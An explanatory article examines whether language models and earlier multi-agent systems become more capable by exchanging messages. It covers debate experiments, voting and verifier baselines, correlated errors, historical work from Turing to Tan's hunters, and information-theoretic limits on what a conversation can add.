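# Can Machines That Converse Make Each Other More Capable?

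## What counts as machines improving each other?

Machines improve each other when one machine's output makes another perform better. In current research, the machines are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they mostly exchange text. Researchers give several models, or several copies of one model, the same problem, show each one what the others wrote, and measure whether the answers get better.

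*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three copies of the model behind ChatGPT. Each face of a cube has a positive whole number, and each corner has the product of the three faces that meet there. The eight corner numbers add up to 1001, and the copies had to choose the sum of the six faces from four options. The correct answer is 31, because the corner total equals the product of the sums of the three pairs of opposite faces, and 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, which makes the sum of the faces 7 + 11 + 13. Working separately, the copies chose 18, 1001 and 31. The researchers' software then pasted each copy's response into the input of the other two and asked for an updated answer, and all three chose 31.

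Two of the three copies finished with a better answer than they started with, but it is harder to say whether the exchange made them more capable. They might have found the mistake on a second attempt without reading anything from the other copies, and one corrected answer is no evidence of how they would do on the next puzzle.

### How language models work, and why copies disagree

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the largest models have trillions of weights. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

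The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Developers then fine-tune the model, which costs much less, by training it further on a selected set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

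After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation and tends to help on hard problems. A model that can also use tools and choose its own steps toward a goal is an agent. Each copy in an experiment like the one with the cube is also an agent, in a loose sense.

Copies of one model have identical weights but often answer differently, mainly because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. One copy may begin with an equation and another with a guess, and the rest of each answer depends on how it began. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the answers may still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces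 the remaining variation to the load on the server. The load determines how many requests the chips process together, which changes the order in which they add numbers and therefore how they round the results. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

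### Performance gains and lasting gains

When the three copies settled on 31, each copy's second answer was better because its input now contained other solutions. No weights changed, and the benefit disappears when that input is removed. This is a performance gain, meaning a better result on the task at hand. A lasting gain stays with the agent after the task, either in its weights or in notes that it stores and consults later.

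Researchers can show a performance gain by comparing the scores of final answers given after discussion with the scores of answers produced without it, on enough questions to rule out luck. To show a lasting gain, they have to test the agent after the conversation ends. The agent has to score higher than it did before while working alone, without the transcript in its input, on problems that nobody discussed. If the improvement depends on stored notes, the agent may keep them during the test, but the problems should still be new because otherwise it may be looking up an old answer.

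Training can make a performance gain last. Du and colleagues suggested that the output of such debates could serve as training data, and *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) pursues that approach. Success in the discussion does not guarantee success in training, so each needs to be measured separately.

### What passes between machines

A message is anything one agent sends that another can use. The simplest kind is text, and a worked solution includes the reasoning as well as the answer. In another problem from Du and colleagues, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy arrived at 225 gems and another at 595, which is correct. After reading the correct solution, the first copy adopted its step for the rubies, getting 140, but still made a mistake with the emeralds, subtracting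 35 from them, and got 560. It reached 595 only in the following round.

A critique points out a fault in someone else's work and doesn't have to include an answer of its own. Agents that build a program together can communicate through shared files, where one agent leaves a function or a list of failed attempts and another finds it hours later. A move in a game is also a message, because the opponent must answer it and a strong move exposes a weakness in the opponent's play, even though the move explains nothing.

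Training examples work differently, because they change the receiver's weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the written reasoning of its large model R1 to fine-tune smaller ones. The student sends no questions to the teacher, so this is at best a one-way conversation, but the change in the student remains after the exchange ends.

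### The same computation without the conversation

Three copies that answer twice make six calls to the model. Comparing them with one copy that answers once confuses the effect of communicating with the effect of using more computation, which can be large. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with figures from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test. A single run got 67.0% of questions right. Five copies that debated got 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over five copies' first answers, before any copy had read another's, got 74.7%. The extra answers accounted for all of the improvement, and the debate then lowered accuracy by about three points.

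Majority voting is therefore one of the two main baselines. Independent agents answer, and the commonest answer wins. Suppose there are three agents, each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chances are:

- all three right: 0.6³ = 21.6%
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%
- exactly one right: 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 28.8%
- none right: 0.4³ = 6.4%

At least two agents are right, and so the vote is right, in 21.6% + 43.2% = 64.8% of cases. (Where wrong answers can differ from each other, one right answer out of three may also produce a tie, as it would have on the cube puzzle.) Voting only helps agents that are right more often than not. If each agent is right 40% of the time, the vote is right in 35.2% of cases.

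The other baseline, best-of-k, needs a verifier: something that tells right answers from wrong ones without relying on the agents' opinions, such as a test suite for a program. Then k agents work alone and the verifier keeps the best result. With a perfect verifier one right answer is enough, so the team fails only when everyone does. For an agent that is right with probability p, the success rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which for three agents at 60% is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. Larger teams do better on both measures:

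| Independent agents, each right 60% of the time | Majority vote | Best-of-k with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 75.3% | more than 99.9% |

Three such agents have to score above 64.8% after a discussion before anyone can credit the discussion for the improvement, or above 93.6% if a perfect verifier was available to choose among their answers. In the 28.8% of cases where only one agent is right, the vote can miss the correct answer, so discussion helps if that agent's reasoning persuades the others. In the 43.2% where two are right, discussion can only do harm. In the 6.4% where all three start out wrong, no vote can produce the right answer, but Du and colleagues found cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one.

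Beating three silent agents is only the minimum, because the talking agents use more tokens. Three agents debating for two rounds make six calls, and in the second round each agent also reads its two peers' answers, which adds six answers' worth of reading. If answers make up a share r of the tokens in an ordinary call (prompt plus answer), the debate uses as many tokens as 6 + 6r independent attempts, which is between 6 and 12. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the general formula for K agents and T rounds as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r. With a question of 100 tokens and answers of 300, r is 0.75 and the debate uses as many tokens as 10.5 independent attempts. In the table, a vote of that size scores around 75%, so a debate that reached 70% would have beaten the vote of three but not a vote using the same number of tokens.

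To show that a discussion helped, it must score higher than a baseline of machines working separately with at least as many resources. If such a baseline scores at least as well while using no more resources than the discussion, that is enough to show that the discussion brought no benefit.

### Shared errors

The figures in the table assume that mistakes are unrelated, but language models' mistakes are correlated. If a model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and fails the other 40%, three copies of it score 60%, whether by majority vote or with a perfect verifier. Real copies fall somewhere between this extreme and independence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that as more copies vote, the result converges on the model's most common answer to each question, whether or not it is right. They express the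 loss as an effective team size, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, three copies have an effective size of 1.5, and adding more copies never raises it above two.

Their measurements on grade-school maths problems, using 13 fairly small models that mostly had to answer before explaining, are consistent with this. A single copy of a model was right 34.3% of the time and a vote among five copies was right 34.1% of the time, although at least one copy in a group of 30 was right on 54.4% of the problems.

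Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In a test of legal knowledge, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them alone scored 90.5% (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). Even a perfect way of choosing among the answers fails when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of one set of maths problems. Experimenters therefore have to run the baseline on the same questions instead of calculating it from the average score.

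### Second attempts and other costs

Discussion also gives every agent a second attempt, which might help even without messages from peers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents revise their answers over two further rounds, accuracy on the grade-school problems rose by 26.5 points with one peer and by 26.6 points with 29. If the peers' messages had produced most of the gain, 29 peers should have helped more than one. A good part of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before committing to an answer, since a single agent with five times the tokens improved by 12.4 points. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) controls for the second attempt by having copies of a model correct their own work in isolation, and reports that they did better than identical copies in an unguided debate.

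"Equal cost" can mean several things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to tools or verifiers, and no experiment can hold all of them equal. For example, independent copies can run side by side, while each round of discussion has to wait for the one before. Comparisons with strict baselines have also produced different results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams given equal reasoning tokens on questions that require linking several facts. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) matched computing budgets and found that well-configured teams did better, especially those in which models combine drafts from several others.

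The same logic applies to lasting gains. If developers fine-tune a model on transcripts of debates and it then does better on new problems, the extra training might have helped even if the data hadn't come from debates. A fair test would compare this model with a second copy that gets the same amount of training on answers from agents working alone, with a vote or a verifier choosing which answers to keep.

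## Where did the idea come from?

### Turing and Good

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked what happens to an idea after it enters a mind. He was answering an objection from Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843, in effect, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea briefly and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing.

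Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in return. A few are supercritical, and a single idea may lead them to a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. The comparison also covered only one mind at a time, not machines exchanging ideas.

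In the same paper, Turing does argue for teaching machines through language. He wanted to start with a simple "child" program and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. But these carry very little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit a great many times. Turing concluded that the teacher needs a second channel for instructions. He reported teaching one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

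Machines that talk to each other appear a year later in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk Turing gave in 1951. Most of it is about a machine taught by a human schoolmaster. The machine would keep an indexed list of every statement it had received or made and every move in its games. When it had to make a choice, it would look up what it had done in similar situations and how that had turned out. The schoolmaster would use two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, to tell it which outcomes were good. Turing argued that even a very elaborate machine would be recognizable as a machine if it could not learn, because it would repeat the same sort of mistake and nobody could correct it by argument.

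In the lecture's last paragraph, Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect machines to take over eventually, citing *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that gave up advanced machinery for fear that machines would come to dominate people.

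Turing gave conversation half a sentence in this argument and did not explain what the machines would discuss or how they would know that a discussion had improved them. The list of past statements would have preserved what they said, so a gain could have lasted. But the machine learns which outcomes are good from the schoolmaster's keys, and two machines talking in private have no schoolmaster. Turing expected a well-educated machine to value other things it had long associated with the pleasure key. That might keep it learning, but it wouldn't guarantee that the ideas it came to prefer were true.

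I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, took the idea further in 1962, three years before his better-known essay on an "intelligence explosion". He pictured an American machine and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and connecting themselves into one. This goes beyond conversation, because the merged machines would not have to put what they know into messages, and neither would remain a separate party that could reject what the other sends.

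### Programs made of many parts

In the early designs, the exchange took place inside a single program. In 1959 Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published Pandemonium, a scheme for recognising patterns with many small routines called demons. Selfridge's test problem was to tell dots from dashes in Morse code sent by hand. Some demons measure features of the signal, others weigh those measurements as evidence for a dot or a dash, and a final demon picks whichever has the most support. The program learns by adjusting the weights. It can also discard features that contribute little and make new ones by altering or combining the useful ones.

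These changes stay in the program, so Pandemonium could make a lasting gain. But the demons hardly converse. They pass numbers upward and never reply to one another, and the score that guides the changes comes from outside them. In the same year, Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who had won.

In *The Scientific Community Metaphor* (1981), William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt argued that scientific research succeeds because many people work at once and follow rival approaches. To imitate some of this, they wrote simplified models of scientific communities in a variant of Ether, a programming language for solving problems in parallel.

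Kornfeld (1979), in *ETHER*, had already described a form of machine criticism. When a goal has several subgoals, an Ether program pursues them all at the same time. It can also run "opponents", which try to show that a subgoal is unattainable. If an opponent succeeds, work on that subgoal stops. For example, a program searching for a square number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 would never finish, but an opponent could show that squares leave remainders of only 0 or 1. This would improve performance by freeing computing time for the rest of the problem, but the gain would last only if the program stored the result and reused it.

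Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) applies the idea to thinking in general. It grew out of work that Minsky and Seymour Papert began at MIT in the early 1970s. Its biggest source was an attempt to make a computer build with children's blocks, using a robotic arm and a video camera. In 270 short essays, Minsky describes a mind as a society of simple processes, or agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. An agent for building a tower, for example, uses other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place.

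Minsky argues that such a society could be intelligent because its members differ. They can have different purposes, methods and ways of representing knowledge. This is a reason to expect more from a mixed group than from identical copies, but the book presents a theory of how one mind works and includes no experiment that tests agents that can communicate against agents that can't.

### Two chatbots that learned nothing

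On 18 September 1972, two programs held a long conversation in English. DOCTOR, a version of the ELIZA program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. PARRY, written by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby at Stanford, simulated a paranoid patient. PARRY ran at Stanford's AI laboratory and DOCTOR on a computer at the research company BBN, and an early computer network linked both to Los Angeles, where the session was run. Vint Cerf published the transcript in *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (1973).

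PARRY brought up horse racing, crooked bookmakers and the Mafia. DOCTOR asked "What does that suggest to you?" six times, and PARRY said "I went to the races" six times. When PARRY remarked that something was clear to it "if not to you", DOCTOR's rules for swapping pronouns generated "Do you think its likely that not to I?" PARRY objected several times, correctly, that DOCTOR kept asking the same questions, but this had no effect because DOCTOR only searched each sentence for words that matched its rules. DOCTOR ended the session by presenting a bill for $399.29.

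PARRY updated its levels of fear, anger and mistrust during a conversation, so what DOCTOR typed could influence its later replies. But neither program could revise its rules or add new ones, so DOCTOR would have asked the same questions even after a year of talking.

### Agreeing on rules and on words

Later researchers built exchanges that did change the participants. The textbook chapter *Learning in Multiagent Systems* describes one by S. S. Sian, called consensus learning, in which agents post hypotheses on a shared board for other agents to confirm, dispute or modify. In the chapter's example, three agents try to predict crop prices from the weather. The first has three observations from Kenya, the second has two from Brazil and the third has one from India.

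The Indian agent first proposes that floods in India raise the price of tea. The Brazilian agent offers a broader rule, that bad weather anywhere raises the price of any crop. The Kenyan agent has seen a drought in which the price of tea rose but the price of cocoa stayed steady, and Kenya is a major producer of tea but not of cocoa. It therefore proposes that bad weather in a country raises a crop's price if the country is a major producer of that crop. The other two agents give this rule confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. The system combines two confidences a and b as a + b − ab, which gives 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. All three agents accept the rule.

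The Indian agent ends up with a general rule that one observation could not have supported, and keeps it afterwards. A single program with all six observations could have found the same rule, so the benefit comes from pooling what the agents had seen. The broad rule scored 0.78, even though the steady cocoa price contradicts it, because the formula counts a proposed modification as support. Slightly different confidences would have led the agents to agree on that rule, despite one agent's evidence against it.

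In the late 1990s Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, had machines invent a vocabulary. The robots in his Talking Heads experiment were cameras on movable mounts, facing a board with coloured shapes. Software agents took turns controlling them. One agent chose a shape, found a feature that distinguished it from the others, and produced a word for that feature, making one up if necessary. The second agent guessed which shape the first had chosen. After a correct guess, both strengthened the link between the word and the feature and weakened competing links. After a wrong guess, the first agent pointed out the intended shape, and the second could store the word with a new meaning. Over many rounds, the agents came to share a set of words.

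An agent could not have made this lasting gain alone, because it depends on agreement with others. It is also an unusually favourable case for learning by conversation, because agreement is all the agents need. Any word for "red" works as long as everyone uses it. But agents can agree on the answer to a maths problem, or on a forecast of cocoa prices, and still be wrong.

### Tan's hunters

Ming Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) made the comparison that most earlier work lacked. It examined whether learning agents that communicated would outperform the same number of agents that did not, and what drawbacks communication would have.

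The agents were hunters on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, chasing prey that moved at random. At each step a hunter or prey could move up, down, left or right, and in the basic task a hunter caught the prey by reaching the same cell. Hunters received a reward for a capture and a penalty for every other move. They could see only a limited distance. With a visual depth of 2, for example, a hunter saw the 5 by 5 cells around itself, so the closest prey was either in one of 25 positions or out of sight. With four possible moves in each of these 26 situations, the hunter's whole knowledge fit in a table of 104 numbers.

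The numbers in this table estimate how much reward each move will eventually bring. The hunters updated them by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. After making move a in situation x, receiving reward r and arriving in situation y, a hunter changes its estimate as follows:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β[r + γV(y) − Q(x, a)]

V(y) is the highest estimate for any move in the new situation. The learning rate β sets how far the estimate shifts each time, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In a simplified example that ignores the penalty for moving, the prey stands still, the reward is 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time a hunter steps onto the prey, its estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it arrives beside the prey, its estimate for the move that brought it there rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The estimates spread backwards from the prey one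 step per visit, so learning takes many hunts. Tan measured the average number of steps to a capture during training, when hunters still chose their moves partly at random, and again in a test after their performance had settled.

In the first experiments, agents shared what they sensed. Tan gave a single hunter a scout that wandered at random and could not catch anything, but reported its moves and what it saw. If the scout is three cells to the right of the hunter and the prey is two cells to the left of the scout, the hunter can work out that the prey is one cell to its right. Hunters with a scout needed fewer steps to catch the prey, and the advantage grew with the scout's range of vision.

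When two hunters scouted for each other, the benefit depended on how far they could see. At the longest of three visual depths, they beat two independent hunters in both training and testing. At the middle one, they were better only in the test. At the shortest, sharing slowed training and didn't help in the test. Tan explained that a short-sighted partner could not keep the prey in view long enough for the other hunter to learn how to catch up with it.

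In the next experiments, the hunters shared what they had learned. In one version, both hunters used and updated the same table. In another, they kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In a third, a hunter that caught a prey sent the other a full record of the episode's situations, moves and rewards, and the other replayed it to update its own table. In charts covering the first 500 trials, all these pairs learned faster than independent hunters, and Tan found no conclusive evidence that one method was better than another. Hunters that received episodes from an expert, which always took the shortest path to the prey, learned fastest. The independent hunters eventually caught up, so sharing sped up learning but didn't improve the hunters' final skill.

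The amount of communication depended on the method. When N hunters average their tables, each sends its table to the N − 1 others. For two hunters with a visual depth of 2, each exchange means sending 104 table entries, which is about 10 per step if they average every 10 steps and about one every two steps if they average every 200. Averaging more often was not always better, since the best interval varied with how far the hunters could see. Exchanging episodes requires at most one short record per step, and it works between hunters with different eyesight as long as each can interpret the other's record.

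Tan then made the prey harder to catch by requiring two hunters to be on its cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often chased different ones and failed. Hunters that could also see their partner learned to work together, but they started more slowly because they had more to learn. At a visual depth of 2, adding the partner's position increases the number of situations from 26 to 26 × 26 = 676. Hunters that also shared their sensations started even more slowly but performed best by the end of the 10,000-trial runs. Even with only one prey, the cooperating hunters did clearly better, which Tan took as a sign that they had learned to herd it. Hunters that only watched their partner also outperformed the independent ones, so part of the improvement required no messages.

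### Twice the hunters, twice the experience

Tan compared equal numbers of hunters, but each hunter in a pair that shares everything learns from twice as much experience. Hamid Berenji and David Vengerov, in *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cite Whitehead's 1991 theoretical result that K agents that each learn for N steps can at best match one agent that learns for K × N steps. They read Tan's results as confirming it. If so, two hunters that pool their experience save time, but a single hunter that trained for twice as long would become just as good. Comparing three debating copies of a language model with one copy that answers once has the same problem.

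Berenji and Vengerov also found conditions in which the limit did not hold. Their agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with hidden, shifting travel costs and chose among ten opportunities that could vanish before they arrived. Agents that shared one policy, each in its own world, did better than independent agents with K times as many steps. But when agents shared a policy in the same world, they did much worse than independent ones. Berenji and Vengerov attribute this to a loss of diversity, since agents with the same policy tend to favour the same opportunities and only the first to arrive can collect the reward.

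Closer coordination still does not reliably help, even on simple grids. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent learning with centralized learning in a predator–prey world where agents differed in speed and stamina. Centralized learning did not consistently improve results and often did worse, even when the agents could see everything.

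### What remained untested

None of these projects tested Turing's remark directly. DOCTOR and PARRY used English but could not learn from it. Tan's hunters learned, but they exchanged only positions, tables and records of moves, and could not explain or criticise a strategy. Tan listed as open questions whether agents could learn to communicate, learn which information to attend to, or divide the work and specialise.

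The experiments also show little about how far mutual improvement can go. On the task that one hunter could do alone, sharing experience did not raise final performance. Pooling what the hunters could see did raise it, but that gain depended on the partner continuing to send reports. The hunters practised and were tested on the same kind of grid, so nobody knows whether learning together would have prepared them better for an unfamiliar problem.

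Another gap is that messages can contain errors. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* points out that communication can add incomplete or false information to an agent's knowledge and make learning harder. The hunters mostly avoided this problem because their partners' reports were accurate, and a hunter that moved onto the prey's cell got its reward whatever its partners had told it. Two machines that make each other more capable by talking would often have to judge claims without a comparable way to check them.

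## What can a conversation add in principle?

Two machines that know nothing about next year's cocoa harvest cannot learn about it by asking each other. The same doubt applies to Turing's machines sharpening their wits in private, because every message a machine sends comes from something it already had. A theorem in information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, confirms this doubt but leaves room for three kinds of gain.

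### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the fact in question. A is everything the first machine holds, including its weights and whatever it has read, B is everything the second machine holds, and M is the full record of the messages between them. H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits. A yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and a question whose answer is certain has none. H(Y | M) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has read the messages. The information that the messages carry about Y is the difference:

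I(Y; M) = H(Y) − H(Y | M)

I(Y; A, B) is the same quantity for someone who has both machines' data instead of their messages. The machines compute the messages from A and B, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with Y. The data processing inequality then states:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; A, B)

The messages can't carry more information about the world than the two machines hold together. Suppose someone has both the data and the messages. Their information about Y equals I(Y; A, B) plus whatever the messages add to the data. The messages add nothing, because they came from the data and some irrelevant random choices. The same total also equals I(Y; M) plus whatever the data add to the messages, which is zero or more. So I(Y; M) can't exceed I(Y; A, B).

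This limit depends on the machines' combined information, and each machine alone may have much less. The first machine can gain up to I(Y; B | A), which is the information about Y in B that A lacks. The limit also assumes that no new data arrives during the conversation. If one machine runs a program, takes a measurement or looks something up, the result counts as new data and the limit rises.

Within the limit, machines can still pool different data, work out consequences of information they already have, or pick good proposals from a larger number of bad ones.

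### Pooling

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which two agents can determine an answer only by pooling what they know. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely and the delivery is independent of the order, neither agent alone has any information about whether the two match, but together they have the full bit of information needed to tell.

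However, the agents have to send the right information. If each reports only its estimate of the probability that the connectors match, both will report 50% whatever they have seen, and neither will learn whether the connectors match. Chu and Shen tested this with a larger version of the task, in which orders and products also had a capacity and a temperature rating. A formula that combined the agents' probability estimates got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60 right.

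They also tested whether it helps to ask before answering. One agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. Without a question, the agent with the 64-entry manual has to send roughly 64 bits to be reliable, but naming the entry takes six bits and the reply takes one. With a limit of 64 tokens, agents that asked first got all 100 cases right, compared with 74 when the agent with the manual had to send entries without being asked for one. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compressed the manual enough to fit in one message, so asking helped by saving space, and a single long message could have done the same job.

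### Agreement and accuracy

People often treat agreement as a sign that a discussion has worked. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people must agree under certain conditions. Suppose they start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, and then see different evidence. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal.

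In the proof, common knowledge narrows the possibilities to a set that both people recognise. If the first person would assign the event a probability of q₁ whatever evidence they saw within that set, then the event's probability across the whole set, which is an average of those probabilities, is also q₁. The same reasoning gives q₂ for the second person. Since both are the probability of the same event across the same set, q₁ = q₂.

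In Aumann's illustration, two people who initially consider every bias equally likely each toss the same coin once. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each might have tossed the coin several times, 2/3 could mean one head in one toss or three heads in four, so they may need several rounds of exchanging estimates.

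*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that such a dialogue always ends in agreement if each person's evidence can take only a finite number of forms. The two take turns stating a probability, and each statement can rule out some possibilities. Because the number of possibilities is finite, the statements eventually reveal nothing new. The probabilities are then common knowledge and must be equal. Before that, the two may repeat the same conflicting opinions for any number of rounds. They may also state the same probability and later change it. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs a case in which two perfectly rational speakers each say 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4.

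But the opinion they end up with isn't always the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. The agents with the connectors agree on 50% from the start, their agreement is common knowledge, and they will never learn whether the order was correct. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If one type of connector made up 51% of both orders and deliveries, an agent would report 51% or 49% depending on which type it had seen, and the other agent could infer the type from the number. This only works if the agents calculate exactly and notice a difference of two points. Such cases are not rare for agents that round, because they would report "about half" for either type.

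Two agents can agree immediately on which action is best and still lose most of the reward that a fuller exchange would have earned. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) constructed games in which the best reward is 1, but agents who agree immediately earn at most 2^(−c/2), where c is the number of bits that an ideal exchange would need. If c is 10, they earn at most 1/32.

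*Collaborative Prediction* (2025), however, proves that when two ideal reasoners agree, their prediction is at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of their combined data. This doesn't help with the connectors, because no weighted sum of "what was ordered" and "what was delivered" predicts a match better than chance. Agreement is more trustworthy when each party's evidence is informative on its own.

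Language models are not ideal reasoners with a shared prior, and *TRACE* (2026) notes that applying Aumann's theorem to their debates is a modelling assumption. The paper treats consensus among models with correlated errors as weak evidence. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, debate does not change a model's expected belief in an answer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, count this result among the arguments against relying on discussion.

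Models' probabilities can also be misleading. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that exchange probabilities with agents that exchange only recommended actions. In a theoretical example, agents that exchange only actions keep repeating the first recommendation, which is the wrong choice a quarter of the time given all the evidence. Exact probabilities would have conveyed all the evidence. But when language models each saw part of a maze and had to find a way through together, the probabilities they stated were often no more useful than a recommendation alone. They became more useful after the researchers calibrated them, so that actions given a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time.

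### Computation

The inequality counts everything the data imply as information already in the data, even if nobody has worked it out. For example, the number 8051 determines its prime factors, so H(Y | A) is zero for any machine that has the number, and a message saying "83 × 97" adds no information about them. The message is still useful to a machine that hasn't found the factors. The same is true of the cube puzzle, where each of the three copies had all the numbers it needed but two got the answer wrong.

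Chu and Shen found that a model can have information but fail to use it. They gave a model a compressed manual with 1,024 entries. The model received the whole manual but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With the same message and eight times the allowance for reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly.

Conversation can therefore help by spreading out the work, but one machine could often do the same work alone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* uses the inequality to argue for the single machine. Suppose one machine has all the material for a task, while a team's final member sees only messages that the other members wrote from that material. The single machine could write the same messages itself and then answer as the final member would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the team's. Averaged over four models and two sets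 of questions, a single agent got 39.0% right with 500 reasoning tokens, and a debating team with the same total got 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but that was too few tokens for either arrangement to reason usefully.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that this argument assumes that the total number of reasoning tokens stays fixed and that the single agent doesn't get worse as its input grows. Real models often do get worse. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result about centralised decisions and concludes that hierarchies of agents are necessary only because of constraints, mainly the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

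Anchan and Sen quantified the trade-off for an agent that reconciles a long ledger one transaction at a time. In their illustration, a fresh agent has about a 1% chance of making a mistake, which rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th because the record of its earlier work keeps growing. Handing the job to a fresh agent with a short summary resets the record, but each handoff has about a 2% chance of losing something that matters. They then measured both effects in a real model and predicted that a chain of agents doing five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent when the ledger reached about ten transactions. The chain did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions).

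A fresh start doesn't require a second agent. Anchan and Sen mention a method in which one agent condenses its finished work and removes the details from its input, which has much the same effect. But a second agent makes it possible to work in parallel.

### Selection

Finding the factors of 8051 by dividing it by one prime after another takes 23 attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. When checking is this much easier than finding, one machine can make many proposals, most of them wrong, and another can keep the right ones. The result depends heavily on the checker's mistakes.

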